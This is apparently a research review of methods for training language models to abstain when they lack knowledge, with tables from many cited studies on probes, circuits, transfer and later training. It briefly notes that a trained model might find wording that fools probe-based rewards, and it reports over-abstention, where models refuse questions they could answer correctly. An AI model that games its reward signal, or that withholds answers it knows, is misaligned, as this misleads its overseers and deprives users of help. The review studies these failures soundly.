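*Features as Rewards* avoids part of the problem by running its probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained can't raise its reward by changing its activations. It might still find wording that the probes misjudge. Using a probe only to label data before training puts even less optimization pressure on the probe, because training never rewards a higher probe score.

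Whichever method they use, developers should keep some questions out of training, grade the trained model's answers to them, and fit a new probe on part of that set. They should then test the old and new probes on the rest. If the old probe does worse but the new one does well, the signal has moved and refitting the probe is enough. If both do badly, training may have weakened the signal, and an earlier version of the model may be better.

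## Testing whether abstention follows knowledge or surface cues

A model trained to abstain may have some internal signal of whether it can produce the answer, and abstain when that signal is weak. Alternatively, it may have learned that rare names, certain topics or certain phrasings go with "I don't know", and abstain when a question contains them. The second explanation is plausible because a probe can predict many of a model's errors from a question's topic alone.

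Abstaining based on knowledge and abstaining based on surface cues both lower the error rate on questions like those in the training set. The difference matters when the questions or the model's knowledge change. A model that relies on cues will withhold obscure facts it has learned and guess at little-known details about famous people. If later training adds facts about rare subjects, the model will probably keep abstaining on them.

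### Why an ordinary test set can't decide

Suppose a test has 50 questions about famous people and 50 about obscure ones, and the model knows the answers to 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. The table compares two hypothetical versions of the model. One abstains on every question about an obscure person. The other abstains when a signal of its own knowledge indicates that it doesn't know the answer, and this signal is wrong for one question in five.

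| Questions | Number | Abstentions, fame rule | Abstentions, knowledge signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, known | 40 | 0 | 8 |
| Famous, unknown | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Obscure, known | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Obscure, unknown | 40 | 40 | 32 |

Both versions abstain on 40 of the 50 unknown questions and 10 of the 50 known ones. Both therefore have 50% coverage, 20% selective risk and 20% over-abstention, and no commonly used measure distinguishes them. They differ most clearly in the two middle rows, which contain only a fifth of the questions, and few papers report such questions separately. Kang and colleagues found that abstention rises with unfamiliarity, but both explanations predict this, so the finding doesn't show which is correct.

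### Four tests that could decide

| Test | Example | If abstention follows knowledge | If it follows cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched questions | The birthplaces of two equally obscure tennis players, only one of which the model knows | It abstains on the unknown one | It abstains equally on both |
| Famous person, obscure attribute | Marie Curie's birthplace, and her first street address in Paris | It answers the first and abstains on the second | It answers both |
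| Teaching a fact | Blaine Willenborg's birthplace, before and after training on the fact | It abstains before and answers after | It abstains both times |
| Another model's labels | Llama, trained on its own labels or on Mistral's | On questions only Llama knows, its own labels make it answer much more | The source of the labels matters little, if both sets have the same number of "I don't know" targets |

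The first test takes the least work, because a developer who has already labelled questions as known or unknown by sampling can pick some from each group with the same wording and equally rare names. With 100 questions from each group, a gap of about 14 percentage points in abstention rate would be unlikely to arise by chance.

The second test needs a control, because the type of attribute can itself be a cue. Models rarely know street addresses, so a model could learn to abstain whenever it is asked for one. The test should therefore include some obscure attributes that the model does know.

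Teaching the model a fact about Willenborg also makes the name more familiar. The developer should therefore ask another question about Willenborg's life, which the model should still decline to answer, and questions about people who did not appear in the new training. Otherwise, the developer could mistake a general drop in abstention for new knowledge.

A model's explanation for abstaining can be wrong, so asking for one can't replace these tests. When Ling and colleagues asked models to explain abstentions caused by an "Unknown" option, at least 94.6% of the explanations attributed the abstention to the problem itself, although every problem had a definite answer.

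Of the four tests, only the label swap appears to have a published result for a model trained to abstain. No one seems to have compared known and unknown questions of equal rarity in such a model, separated a person's fame from the obscurity of the attribute, or taught the model a fact and asked again. The closest substitutes are experiments by Kadavath and colleagues, which measured P(IK), a model's trained estimate of whether it knows the answer, rather than abstention. They compared P(IK) across two models on the same questions and measured how it rose when the prompt contained the answer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) calls the effect of fine-tuning data on abstention underexplored and traces abstention to individual fine-tuning examples. The same method might also show which features of a question a model has learned to associate with "I don't know".

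### Training on another model's labels

Cheng and colleagues label questions separately for each model to make it judge its own knowledge instead of recognising patterns in the questions. The table gives further results from their label-swap experiment, described earlier. Each version of Llama 2 7B Chat was tested against Llama's own labels.

| Source of labels | Abstained on unknown | Abstained on known | Truthful rate | Estimated AUROC |
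|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 84% | 43% | 74.8% | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 61% | 69.0% | 0.79 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 97% | 81% | 61.9% | 0.75 |

The abstention rates are calculated from the reported results. The AUROC is estimated from those rates, using the common assumption that the tendency to abstain follows two bell curves of equal width, one for known questions and one for unknown questions. Unlike the truthful rate, the AUROC doesn't depend on how often the model abstains.

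Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model needs its own labels. In support of this, the truthful rate drops when a model is trained on other models' labels. But most of the drop comes from the extra "I don't know" targets in that data. Llama separated the questions it knew from those it didn't almost as well with Mistral's labels as with its own.

This small loss has two possible explanations. Llama may have learned general signs of a hard trivia question, which hold for all three models. Or the models may have learned mostly the same facts, in which case Mistral's labels are a slightly noisy copy of Llama's and could train the same internal signal. Results on the questions where the two sets of labels disagree would help distinguish these explanations, but Cheng and colleagues report only totals.

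### Name recognition inside a model

Another approach is to look inside the model for whatever makes it abstain. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) did this for Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders. These are networks that break a model's activations into thousands of components, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers asked the models for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

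Across all four types of entity, one latent was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The first activated on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine", and the second activated on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented title "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues then changed these latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-name latent raised abstention to almost 100% for every type of entity. Altering the weights so the model could no longer produce that latent's direction greatly reduced abstention. Strengthening the known-name latent reduced abstention only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

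The strengthening was about twice the size of the activations, so it shows what the latent can do but not how much it normally does. Removing the direction is better evidence of its normal role. The autoencoders came from the base model, before chat training, which suggests that training Gemma to abstain used a recognition signal that already existed. This counts against an explanation based purely on wording, because which names a model recognises depends on its training text.

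Ferrando and colleagues labeled whole entities and discarded those for which the model recalled only one attribute correctly. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the latents distinguish between facts about the same entity that the model can and can't recall.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that predict errors on individual questions. In Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, they found one whose activation, measured after the question and before the answer, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this latent was active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as a patient's condition. They did not test whether it caused the model to abstain.

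### Why recognising a name is not knowing the fact

Anthropic found a related circuit in its Claude 3.5 Haiku model in 2025. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes it as a default of declining to answer, which "known entity" features suppress. Features that are active whenever the model replies as an assistant activate a second group, which represents being unable to answer. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, turns off the second group. By changing these features directly, Anthropic's researchers could make the model act as if it knew something it didn't, or as if it didn't know something it did.

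The circuit can fail when the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. In one case, the model was asked to name a paper by a particular author and gave a false answer, apparently because the author's name was familiar enough to turn off its default of declining to answer. The researchers left open whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows or only a plausible guess based on the name.

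Such misfires are expected because a name appears in far more training text than any one fact about the person or place it refers to. A model may have processed thousands of pages that mention an actor, none of which name the actor's grandmother. Conversely, a little-known village may appear mainly in one widely copied sentence that gives its population, so the model learns the population and almost nothing else about the village.

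The forum post gives an example of a model recognizing an entity without recalling the right fact. In Arabic, Gemma 2 2B confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet changing the model's entity features still has the usual effect on the answer.

Familiarity therefore falls between knowledge and surface cues. Like knowledge, it depends on the particular model, but it applies to the name rather than the answer. The test that asks about obscure attributes of famous people best separates familiarity from knowledge.

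### A circuit for answering or abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer or abstain in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured it just before the first token of the reply, as the score of the most likely token that begins an answer minus the score of the most likely token that begins an abstention. The models nearly always answered when this margin was positive and abstained when it was negative (a 97.6% match).

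The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. Even so, it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave each attention head and MLP block a gate adjustable between off and on. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first with a pressure to open every gate and then with a pressure to close them all. Components whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close counted as promoting answers, and those whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open counted as promoting abstention. The two groups made up a median of 5.2% of all components. Those promoting answers tended to be in earlier layers, and those promoting abstention in later ones, where they often failed to reverse the decision.

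Strengthening the two groups by up to three times had these average effects.

| Change | Wrongly abstained on answerable questions | Wrongly answered unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Stronger answering components | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Stronger abstaining components | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Each change reduced one error and increased the other by a similar amount, as moving a cut-off would. Removing components was more informative. Removing the abstaining components lowered the AUROC of the margin by only 0.03. Removing the answering components lowered it by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for the same number of random components. So the components that promote answers also carry much of the information about which questions have an answer.

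A small classifier trained on the contributions of these components decided correctly on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A classifier trained on the same number of components outside the circuit reached 69.4%. The models therefore contain information about answerability that they don't fully use.

This experiment does not yet show whether the components are linked to a model's knowledge. The questions either had no definitive answer or came with a passage that lacked the answer, so their labels were the same for every model. A component could help detect these questions from the wording of the question or passage, without drawing on facts stored in the weights. Repeating the experiment with questions labeled by whether each model can answer them, and matched for rarity, would test for that link.

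### Invented and rare concepts

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested 23 models on concepts that no model could know. They built more than 60,000 plausible names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A later web search on a sample of the names suggested that 4.6% might exist, but this did not change the findings.

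The table gives the percentage of questions about invented technical terms on which each model failed to abstain.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where is it from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

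Each model knows equally little in every column, so the differences within a row come from the form of the question. GPT-OSS usually recognised that a term did not exist when asked directly, but described its origin in most replies when the question assumed it existed. This suggests that the model does not always check whether it has the answer, and that a signal of unfamiliarity affects its reply under some wordings but not others.

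Larger models were not reliably better at abstaining. Llama 3.3 70B failed to abstain on 50.9% of the questions about meaning, nearly twice the rate of Llama 3.1 8B.

Jung and Gonen also compared how often models abstain on invented and real concepts. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with abstention on rare real concepts, which appeared at most 15 times in the documents, and 0.31 with abstention on common ones. They conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones when testing models.

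The similarity has two possible explanations. Models may abstain on rare concepts because they have learned little about them, or because rare names resemble invented ones. Jung and Gonen did not check which rare concepts each model could describe correctly. If a model abstained as often on those concepts as on invented ones, that would be strong evidence that it was relying on surface cues.

### Measuring knowledge-aware refusal

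*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "knowledge-aware refusal" for abstaining on questions a model doesn't know while answering those it does. The paper's Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of abstaining on a question and its probability of getting it wrong. A value of 1 means the model is always more likely to abstain on questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means the two probabilities are unrelated.

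A single reply doesn't reveal either probability, so they estimate the index in three steps:

1. Ask every question with permission to abstain.
2. Repeat the questions on which the model abstained, this time requiring an answer.
3. Count the right and wrong answers among the questions it answered at first and among those it did not. Then find the correlation ρ between two hidden bell-curve variables, one for abstaining and one for erring, that best explains the four counts.

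The index is then (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models using an index of how well a model chooses when to abstain. They gave five of the models four prompts that encouraged different amounts of abstention. Across these prompts, the index's standard deviation averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 19% to 47% for standard scores. The prompts therefore changed how often the models abstained more than how well they chose when to abstain. On questions generated from Wikipedia, five open models had index values between 0.36 and 0.54. On SimpleQA, Claude models had the highest index, and accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences in the index between models.

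The index measures selectivity well, but it can't establish everything its name implies. Both imaginary models in the first table would score about 0.80, even though one of them decides whether to answer by how famous the person is. Computing the index separately for famous and obscure people would expose this rule, because within each group that model either always answers or always abstains. Researchers could do the same with published SimpleQA results if they added a measure of how rare each subject is.

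### TruthRL's claim to recognise the knowledge boundary

Wei and colleagues make the boldest claim for a trained model, attributing TruthRL's extra abstentions to "a genuine recognition of the knowledge boundary" rather than to general caution. This is somewhat plausible because the training reward depends on whether the model's own current answers are right. If training could find a signal of what the model knows, abstaining based on that signal would earn more reward than following a rough rule about topics.

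TruthRL's main evidence comes from the hard questions described earlier. With retrieved documents, the model abstained on 84.5% of these questions but on only 24% of the full test, so it was not abstaining indiscriminately. However, these questions were hard for every version of the model, so abstaining in response to general signs of difficulty would produce the same result. The model could also have noticed that the documents lacked an answer, which is weak evidence about the facts in its weights.

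Wei and colleagues also grouped replies by the model's confidence. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B abstained less as its confidence rose, but many of its confident answers were wrong. After training, it made far fewer confident errors. This drop could be due to better answers as much as better-chosen abstentions, since better answers also accounted for most of the gain on comparison questions.

The transfer to GSM8K is more informative, because TruthRL trained on factual questions and not on school maths.

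| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

R-Tuning made the model abstain on nearly all the maths problems, most of which it could solve before. The model seems to have been reacting to an unfamiliar kind of question. TruthRL did not cause this over-abstention, which counts against the simplest form of the surface-cue explanation. But the TruthRL model didn't recognise its limits in maths either, since it abstained on only about 18% of the problems it couldn't solve, even if every abstention replaced a wrong answer.

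A comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues gives the claim some independent support. TruthRL chose which questions not to answer about as well as semantic entropy, which is computed from the model's own answers. Comparing TruthRL with a text-only classifier, as suggested earlier for probes, would be a useful further check.

### Weighing the two explanations

There is fairly strong evidence that abstention can depend on more than wording. In Gemma and Claude, signals of whether a name is familiar affect whether the model answers, and these signals reflect the model's own training. There is equally strong evidence that wording matters independently of knowledge, since a model may abstain or confidently describe the same invented term depending on how the question is worded.

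There is moderate evidence that models use information about the specific answer. Gemma 2B's uncertainty latent predicts errors, and when only one of two models knew the answer, that model's P(IK) was slightly higher. TruthRL's results are consistent with this explanation, but other explanations are possible. The evidence is even weaker for supervised fine-tuning, because Llama learned to separate its known and unknown questions nearly as well from another model's labels as from its own.

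Abstention probably depends heavily on a question's familiarity and general difficulty, and also on whether the model knows the particular fact, though how much this adds is unknown. Until someone runs the matched and taught-fact tests on a trained model, developers should say that such a model abstains on questions it tends to get wrong, which they can measure, and not that it knows what it doesn't know.

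## Checking that abstention carries over to new subjects and formats

A developer trains abstention on a limited set of questions, but users can ask about anything. An out-of-domain test measures abstention on subjects, datasets or question formats that were not in the training data. Results so far are mixed. GracefulRL's caution carried over modestly from maths to other subjects, but the selector that did well on TriviaQA scored lower on NQ-Open than it would have by always abstaining.

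### What can change, and what to hold out

| Change | Example | What to hold out of training |
|---|---|---|
| New subject | History to law | Every question on some subjects |
| New dataset | Trivia quizzes to real web searches | One whole dataset and any copies of its questions |
| New format | Multiple choice to open answers | One format, tested on the same facts as the other |
| Added documents | No documents to ten search results | Every prompt that contains documents |
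| New reason for not answering | Facts the model lacks to false premises | One whole type of unanswerable question |

Changing one thing at a time shows which change causes a failure. R-Tuning made a model abstain on 91% of GSM8K problems, but moving from factual questions to school maths changes the subject, the dataset and the kind of reasoning at once. The prompt should also stay the same, since one model stopped abstaining just because the test prompts lacked an instruction.

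Near-copies of training questions can make a test too easy. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) prevents this by keeping all questions derived from the same original on the same side of the split. Half of its 424 out-of-domain questions are unanswerable, so neither always answering nor always abstaining does well. However, 266 of the 424 are about maths, like the training data, so they test abstention on a new dataset more than on a new subject.

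### R-Tuning's claim of a general skill

Zhang and colleagues conclude that abstention is a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task. They trained models on half the subjects in ParaRel or MMLU and tested them on the other half. They also trained on five datasets together and tested on a sixth, HaluEval-QA. Each cell gives the average precision of R-Tuning first and ordinary fine-tuning second.

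| Model | ParaRel, new subjects | MMLU, new subjects | HaluEval-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.41 / 68.42 | 24.75 / 26.08 | 73.85 / 72.11 |
| LLaMA-7B | 74.61 / 78.08 | 68.69 / 66.38 | 77.17 / 76.22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 77.30 / 64.12 | 77.41 / 67.38 | 80.36 / 75.73 |

R-Tuning scores higher in seven of the nine comparisons, but most of the gains are small. The largest, on ParaRel with LLaMA-13B, is partly due to a weak baseline, since ordinary fine-tuning left this model 14 points below the smaller LLaMA-7B. On MMLU, the 3B model did about as well as random guessing, so its confidence could reflect little real knowledge. HaluEval-QA is also not very different from the training data, because its questions come with a passage, as do those in HotpotQA, one of the five training datasets.

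Average precision doesn't use a cut-off, so a model with a good score might still abstain on everything or nothing. Results from the replacing form of R-Tuning show whether the model actually answers or abstains. The next table is calculated from its ParaRel results, where a question counts as known if the original model answered it correctly.

| Model | Subjects | Coverage | Selective risk | Over-abstention |
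|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | Trained | 45% | 17% | 12% |
| | New | 41% | 56% | 37% |
| LLaMA-7B | Trained | 44% | 14% | 16% |
| | New | 28% | 30% | 49% |
| LLaMA-13B | Trained | 44% | 13% | 17% |
| | New | 30% | 24% | 40% |

On new subjects, all three models abstained on more questions they could have answered correctly, and made more mistakes when they did answer. Abstention was still useful. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, LLaMA-7B scored 11 points per hundred questions on the new subjects, compared with −13 after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning had higher average precision for the same model and test, although this was measured on the appending form. On MMLU, over-abstention was already high on the trained subjects, and for the two larger models it was no higher on new ones.

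Zhang and colleagues also tested three sets of questions with false premises, invented concepts or no definite answer. Models trained with R-Tuning abstained on 87% to 99% of them, compared with 2% to 28% for the original models. High abstention on these questions alone is weak evidence of a general skill, because none of them has an answer and a program that always abstains would score 100%. After tuning on MMLU with the replacing form, the 3B model abstained on 98% of questions even when they were ordinary questions about new subjects.

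### Fine-tuned abstainers on other datasets

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested larger changes in subject and format in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*. They used one of four datasets to fine-tune models to abstain on questions the models had answered wrongly, then tested them on another. The datasets were MMLU, HellaSwag, a set of puzzles that link several facts, and a test of naming the propaganda technique in a news article. The researchers also tested whether training based on one model's answers worked for another model.

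Feng and colleagues measure abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which the model either answers correctly or abstains when its answer would have been wrong. It fell by as much as 33.8% when the dataset or model changed. They conclude that fine-tuning relies too much on its training set, and recommend having other language models challenge each answer, which needs no training. Two years later, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* cites their result as evidence that fine-tuned abstention generalises poorly.

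A change in the share of unknown questions could produce a similar drop. Suppose a model learns to always abstain after training on a dataset where it would get 90% of the answers wrong. Its abstain accuracy is 90% on that dataset but 30% on one where it would get only 30% wrong, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

Fine-tuning led to 100% abstention on the linked-fact puzzles, which Feng and colleagues blame on the imbalance in the training questions. Mistral 7B got only about 10% of these puzzles right, so always abstaining would have had an abstain accuracy of about 90%, higher than the 80.5% they report for the best method on that model.

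Counting abstentions can also show whether training has mainly taught a model how often to abstain. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on questions about dated events, with a document for each question. They then tested the models on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, including 1,531 whose answers aren't in the passage.

| Model | Training | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable |
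|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| | Supervised | 1,052 | 665 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 193 | 19 |
| | Supervised | 1,062 | 330 |

Supervised training made the smaller model abstain less and the larger one abstain more. Both ended up abstaining on about 69% of the unanswerable questions. The models seem to have learned a rate of abstention along with some ability to choose when to abstain. Reinforcement learning increased correct abstention on the easier version of the training task, but almost none of that increase carried over to SQuAD. Only 12.4% of the questions in that easier version were unanswerable. When Zhou, Jin and colleagues raised the share to 50%, the model always abstained.

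An internal signal has carried over better between two maths datasets. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained to predict correct solutions on GSM8K beat every baseline at every abstention rate when tested on the much harder OlympiadBench. So did a probe trained on OlympiadBench and tested on GSM8K. Both probes kept the cut-off set on their training dataset, so they needed no labels from the new one. The experiment doesn't test whether the signal carries over to a new subject, however.

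### Moving along a trade-off or improving it

*Abstain-R1* reports that its model's trained abstention carries over to other subjects, with the largest gains in maths, the subject that overlaps most with the model's training. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) gave the same model a harder test, along with two models trained by Trust-Align, a preference method that teaches models to answer only from supplied documents.

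The benchmark asks about the video game Minecraft. 700 of the questions can be answered from wiki pages from before April 2025, and the other 300 concern features added later. The model receives five passages retrieved from the older pages and may also use its own knowledge. To abstain correctly, it must say that it lacks the information; claiming that an unfamiliar item doesn't exist counts as an error. The phrasing of the questions reveals little about which ones are unanswerable. A classifier given the questions without the names of game items could barely separate the two groups (AUROC 0.57).

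Abstain-R1's accuracy and the two untuned models' coverage under the standard prompt are calculated from the published results. The AUROC, which measures how well abstention separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones, is estimated from the abstention rates using the same bell-curve assumption as before.

| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on those | Estimated AUROC |
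|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | 98% | 50.3% | 0.87 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 52.2% | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | 96% | 60.5% | 0.91 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 57.4% | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | – | 0.84 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 61% | 0.90 |

If training only makes a model more cautious about every question, the effect is like raising the cut-off on the same confidence signal. The model abstains correctly more often, but it also withholds more good answers. Training improves this trade-off if the same rise in correct abstention comes with a smaller loss of good answers than raising the cut-off would cause.

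Thakur and colleagues conclude that all three trained models moved along the trade-off seen in 27 other models without improving on it. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Abstain-R1 on correct abstention and attempted more of the answerable questions (78.7%).

The results vary more when each trained model is compared with its own starting point rather than with other models. If the estimate for Qwen2.5 3B is right, changing its cut-off to reach 89.3% correct abstention would still leave it attempting about 64% of the answerable questions. Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6%, so its training seems to have made the trade-off worse here. Abstain-R1's training improved the trade-off somewhat, since with the same prompt, correct abstention rose by 12 points while attempts fell by less than 3. But the prompt alone accounts for 40 of the 52 points in correct abstention that separate Abstain-R1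 from Qwen2.5 3B with the standard prompt.

Trust-Align is at a disadvantage on this test because its training teaches models to abstain whenever the documents lack the answer, even if the models know it. A prompt can have a similar effect. In a separate test with one passage per question, Thakur and colleagues told six untuned models to answer only from the passage. Depending on the model and its settings, the models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones.

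### Useful and useless documents

Giving a model documents can change both what it can answer and how readily it abstains. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B in several ways and tested it on Chinese factual questions. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, calculated from their results.

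| Training | No documents | Ten irrelevant documents | One useful, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 / 57 / 3 | 11 / 53 / 36 | 86 / 14 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 32 / 49 / 19 | 8 / 20 / 72 | 79 / 14 / 7 |
| With irrelevant documents | 40 / 49 / 10 | 33 / 24 / 42 | 64 / 13 / 23 |
| With mixed documents | 41 / 58 / 2 | 41 / 53 / 6 | 83 / 17 / 0 |

Irrelevant documents caused over-abstention even in the untuned model, which abstained on 35.5% of the questions it could answer without them. R-Tuning raised this rate to 67.8%. Without documents, the untuned model abstained on 0% of these questions and the R-Tuned model on 10.5%. A developer who tested only without documents would miss most of the over-abstention.

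When the prompt included one useful document, the untuned model gave the most correct answers. R-Tuning's share of correct answers was 7 points lower, with no reduction in errors. Zhou, Huang and colleagues suggest that the tuned models decline questions they couldn't answer from memory and ignore the document that would help. Their overall accuracy measure, 86.3% for the untuned model and 83.0% for R-Tuning, understates this loss because it gives credit for abstaining on any question the model couldn't answer without documents, even when the answer is in the prompt.

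Training with irrelevant documents tripled the share of right answers when all ten documents were irrelevant, but lowered it by 22 points when one was useful. The mixed training avoided most of that loss, but the model then rarely abstained. Developers who plan to add search should therefore train with both useful and irrelevant documents, and label each question by whether the model can answer it with the documents supplied.

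### Reading a claim of transfer

Four checks catch most of the problems above:

- Base rates. A report should give the share of unknown or unanswerable questions in both training and test, and the scores for always answering and always abstaining. A test with only unanswerable questions can't reveal over-abstention.
- The threshold. If the testers chose a new cut-off using labels from the new dataset, their result shows that the ranking carries over, but not that the model will make good decisions there with its old cut-off.
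- Coverage at equal risk. A lower error rate may come entirely from answering less. The fair comparison is how many questions each model answers at the same selective risk, over several cut-offs if possible. Trust-Align 3B was about as accurate as its base model on the answerable questions it attempted, but attempted less than half as many.
- A prompt-only baseline. The untuned model should get a prompt that permits abstention, including the exact prompt the tuned model uses.

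An experiment by Luo and colleagues shows why the threshold and the prompt both matter. Their editing network, trained to abstain on MuSiQue, made correct decisions on 68.2% of HellaSwag questions, compared with 70.2% for the untuned model when its prompt offered "cannot answer". In a related run trained on αNLI, the abstention score still separated answerable from unanswerable HellaSwag questions with an AUROC of 0.93, so Luo and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the answers and the decision rule rather than to how the score ranked the questions.

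A new cut-off may be enough if a model's confidence scores still tend to rank its right answers above its wrong ones on the new subject or format, but it abstains too often or too rarely. If the ranking fails too, no cut-off will help, and the developer needs training questions that resemble the new use.

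## Keeping abstention through later training and into deployed models

Developers usually make further changes to a model after abstention training. They often train it in reasoning or tool use, which can change how often it abstains even if the new data has nothing to do with abstention. Most of the evidence for this effect comes from unanswerable questions, so it is weaker evidence about questions that have answers the model doesn't know.

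### What each stage changes

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, and others rest on a false premise, leave out a detail or concern events after the model's training. A language model classifies whether each reply abstains, and asking for the missing detail or correcting the premise counts as abstaining. Its labels matched human labels on 88% of a test sample.

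The table shows results for Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage, which allows the stages to be compared separately. Each cell gives accuracy on answerable questions, then the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, averaged over the datasets.

| Latest stage | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 42% / 44% | 50% / 49% |
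| Supervised fine-tuning | 65% / 43% | 70% / 57% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 74% / 53% | 79% / 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 75% / 51% | 79% / 66% |

Preference training raised average abstention by about 10 points in both models, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by one or two. Supervised fine-tuning caused a larger drop in the 8B model that the averages don't show. The model abstained much less often on questions whose context lacks a necessary detail, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions.

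Kirichenko and colleagues' best-known result, an average fall of 24 percentage points after reasoning training, comes from two other pairs of models.

| Original model | Reasoning version | Accuracy | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek R1 Distill | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | s1.1 | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |

The developers of both reasoning versions used supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by another reasoning model, so this fall shows what can happen when a model imitates long solutions that nearly always end in an answer. Commentators often cite it as an effect of reinforcement learning instead. OpenAI's o1, which did go through reinforcement learning, abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models may differ in many other ways.

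The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, improved its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. Changing a deployed model's reasoning budget can therefore change how often it abstains.

### Unanswerable problems during reinforcement learning

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured a larger drop in abstention from reinforcement learning itself. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, using PPO and a right-or-wrong reward, which favours guessing. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's abstention rate on one set of unanswerable maths problems fell from 30% to 8%. The other models' rates also ended near zero on most tests, though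 these models had rarely abstained before training.

Later training can weaken abstention even outside the subject it covers. Ravikumar cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on GSM8K, which involves no tools, made models more likely to call tools they didn't have.

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these, for example by deleting a key condition, and about 87% were properly unanswerable in a manual check. Abstaining earned 1 point on these problems and 0 on the rest. The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning on this mix of problems.

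| Model | Abstained on unanswerable maths | Abstained on unanswerable factual questions | GSM8K accuracy | AMC 2023 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

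In three of the models, the mixture raised abstention far above its level before training. The smallest model learned to abstain on most unanswerable questions only when the share reached 30%.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, because abstention carried over from maths to factual questions. But their factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so it can't rule out the models also abstaining on many questions they could answer.

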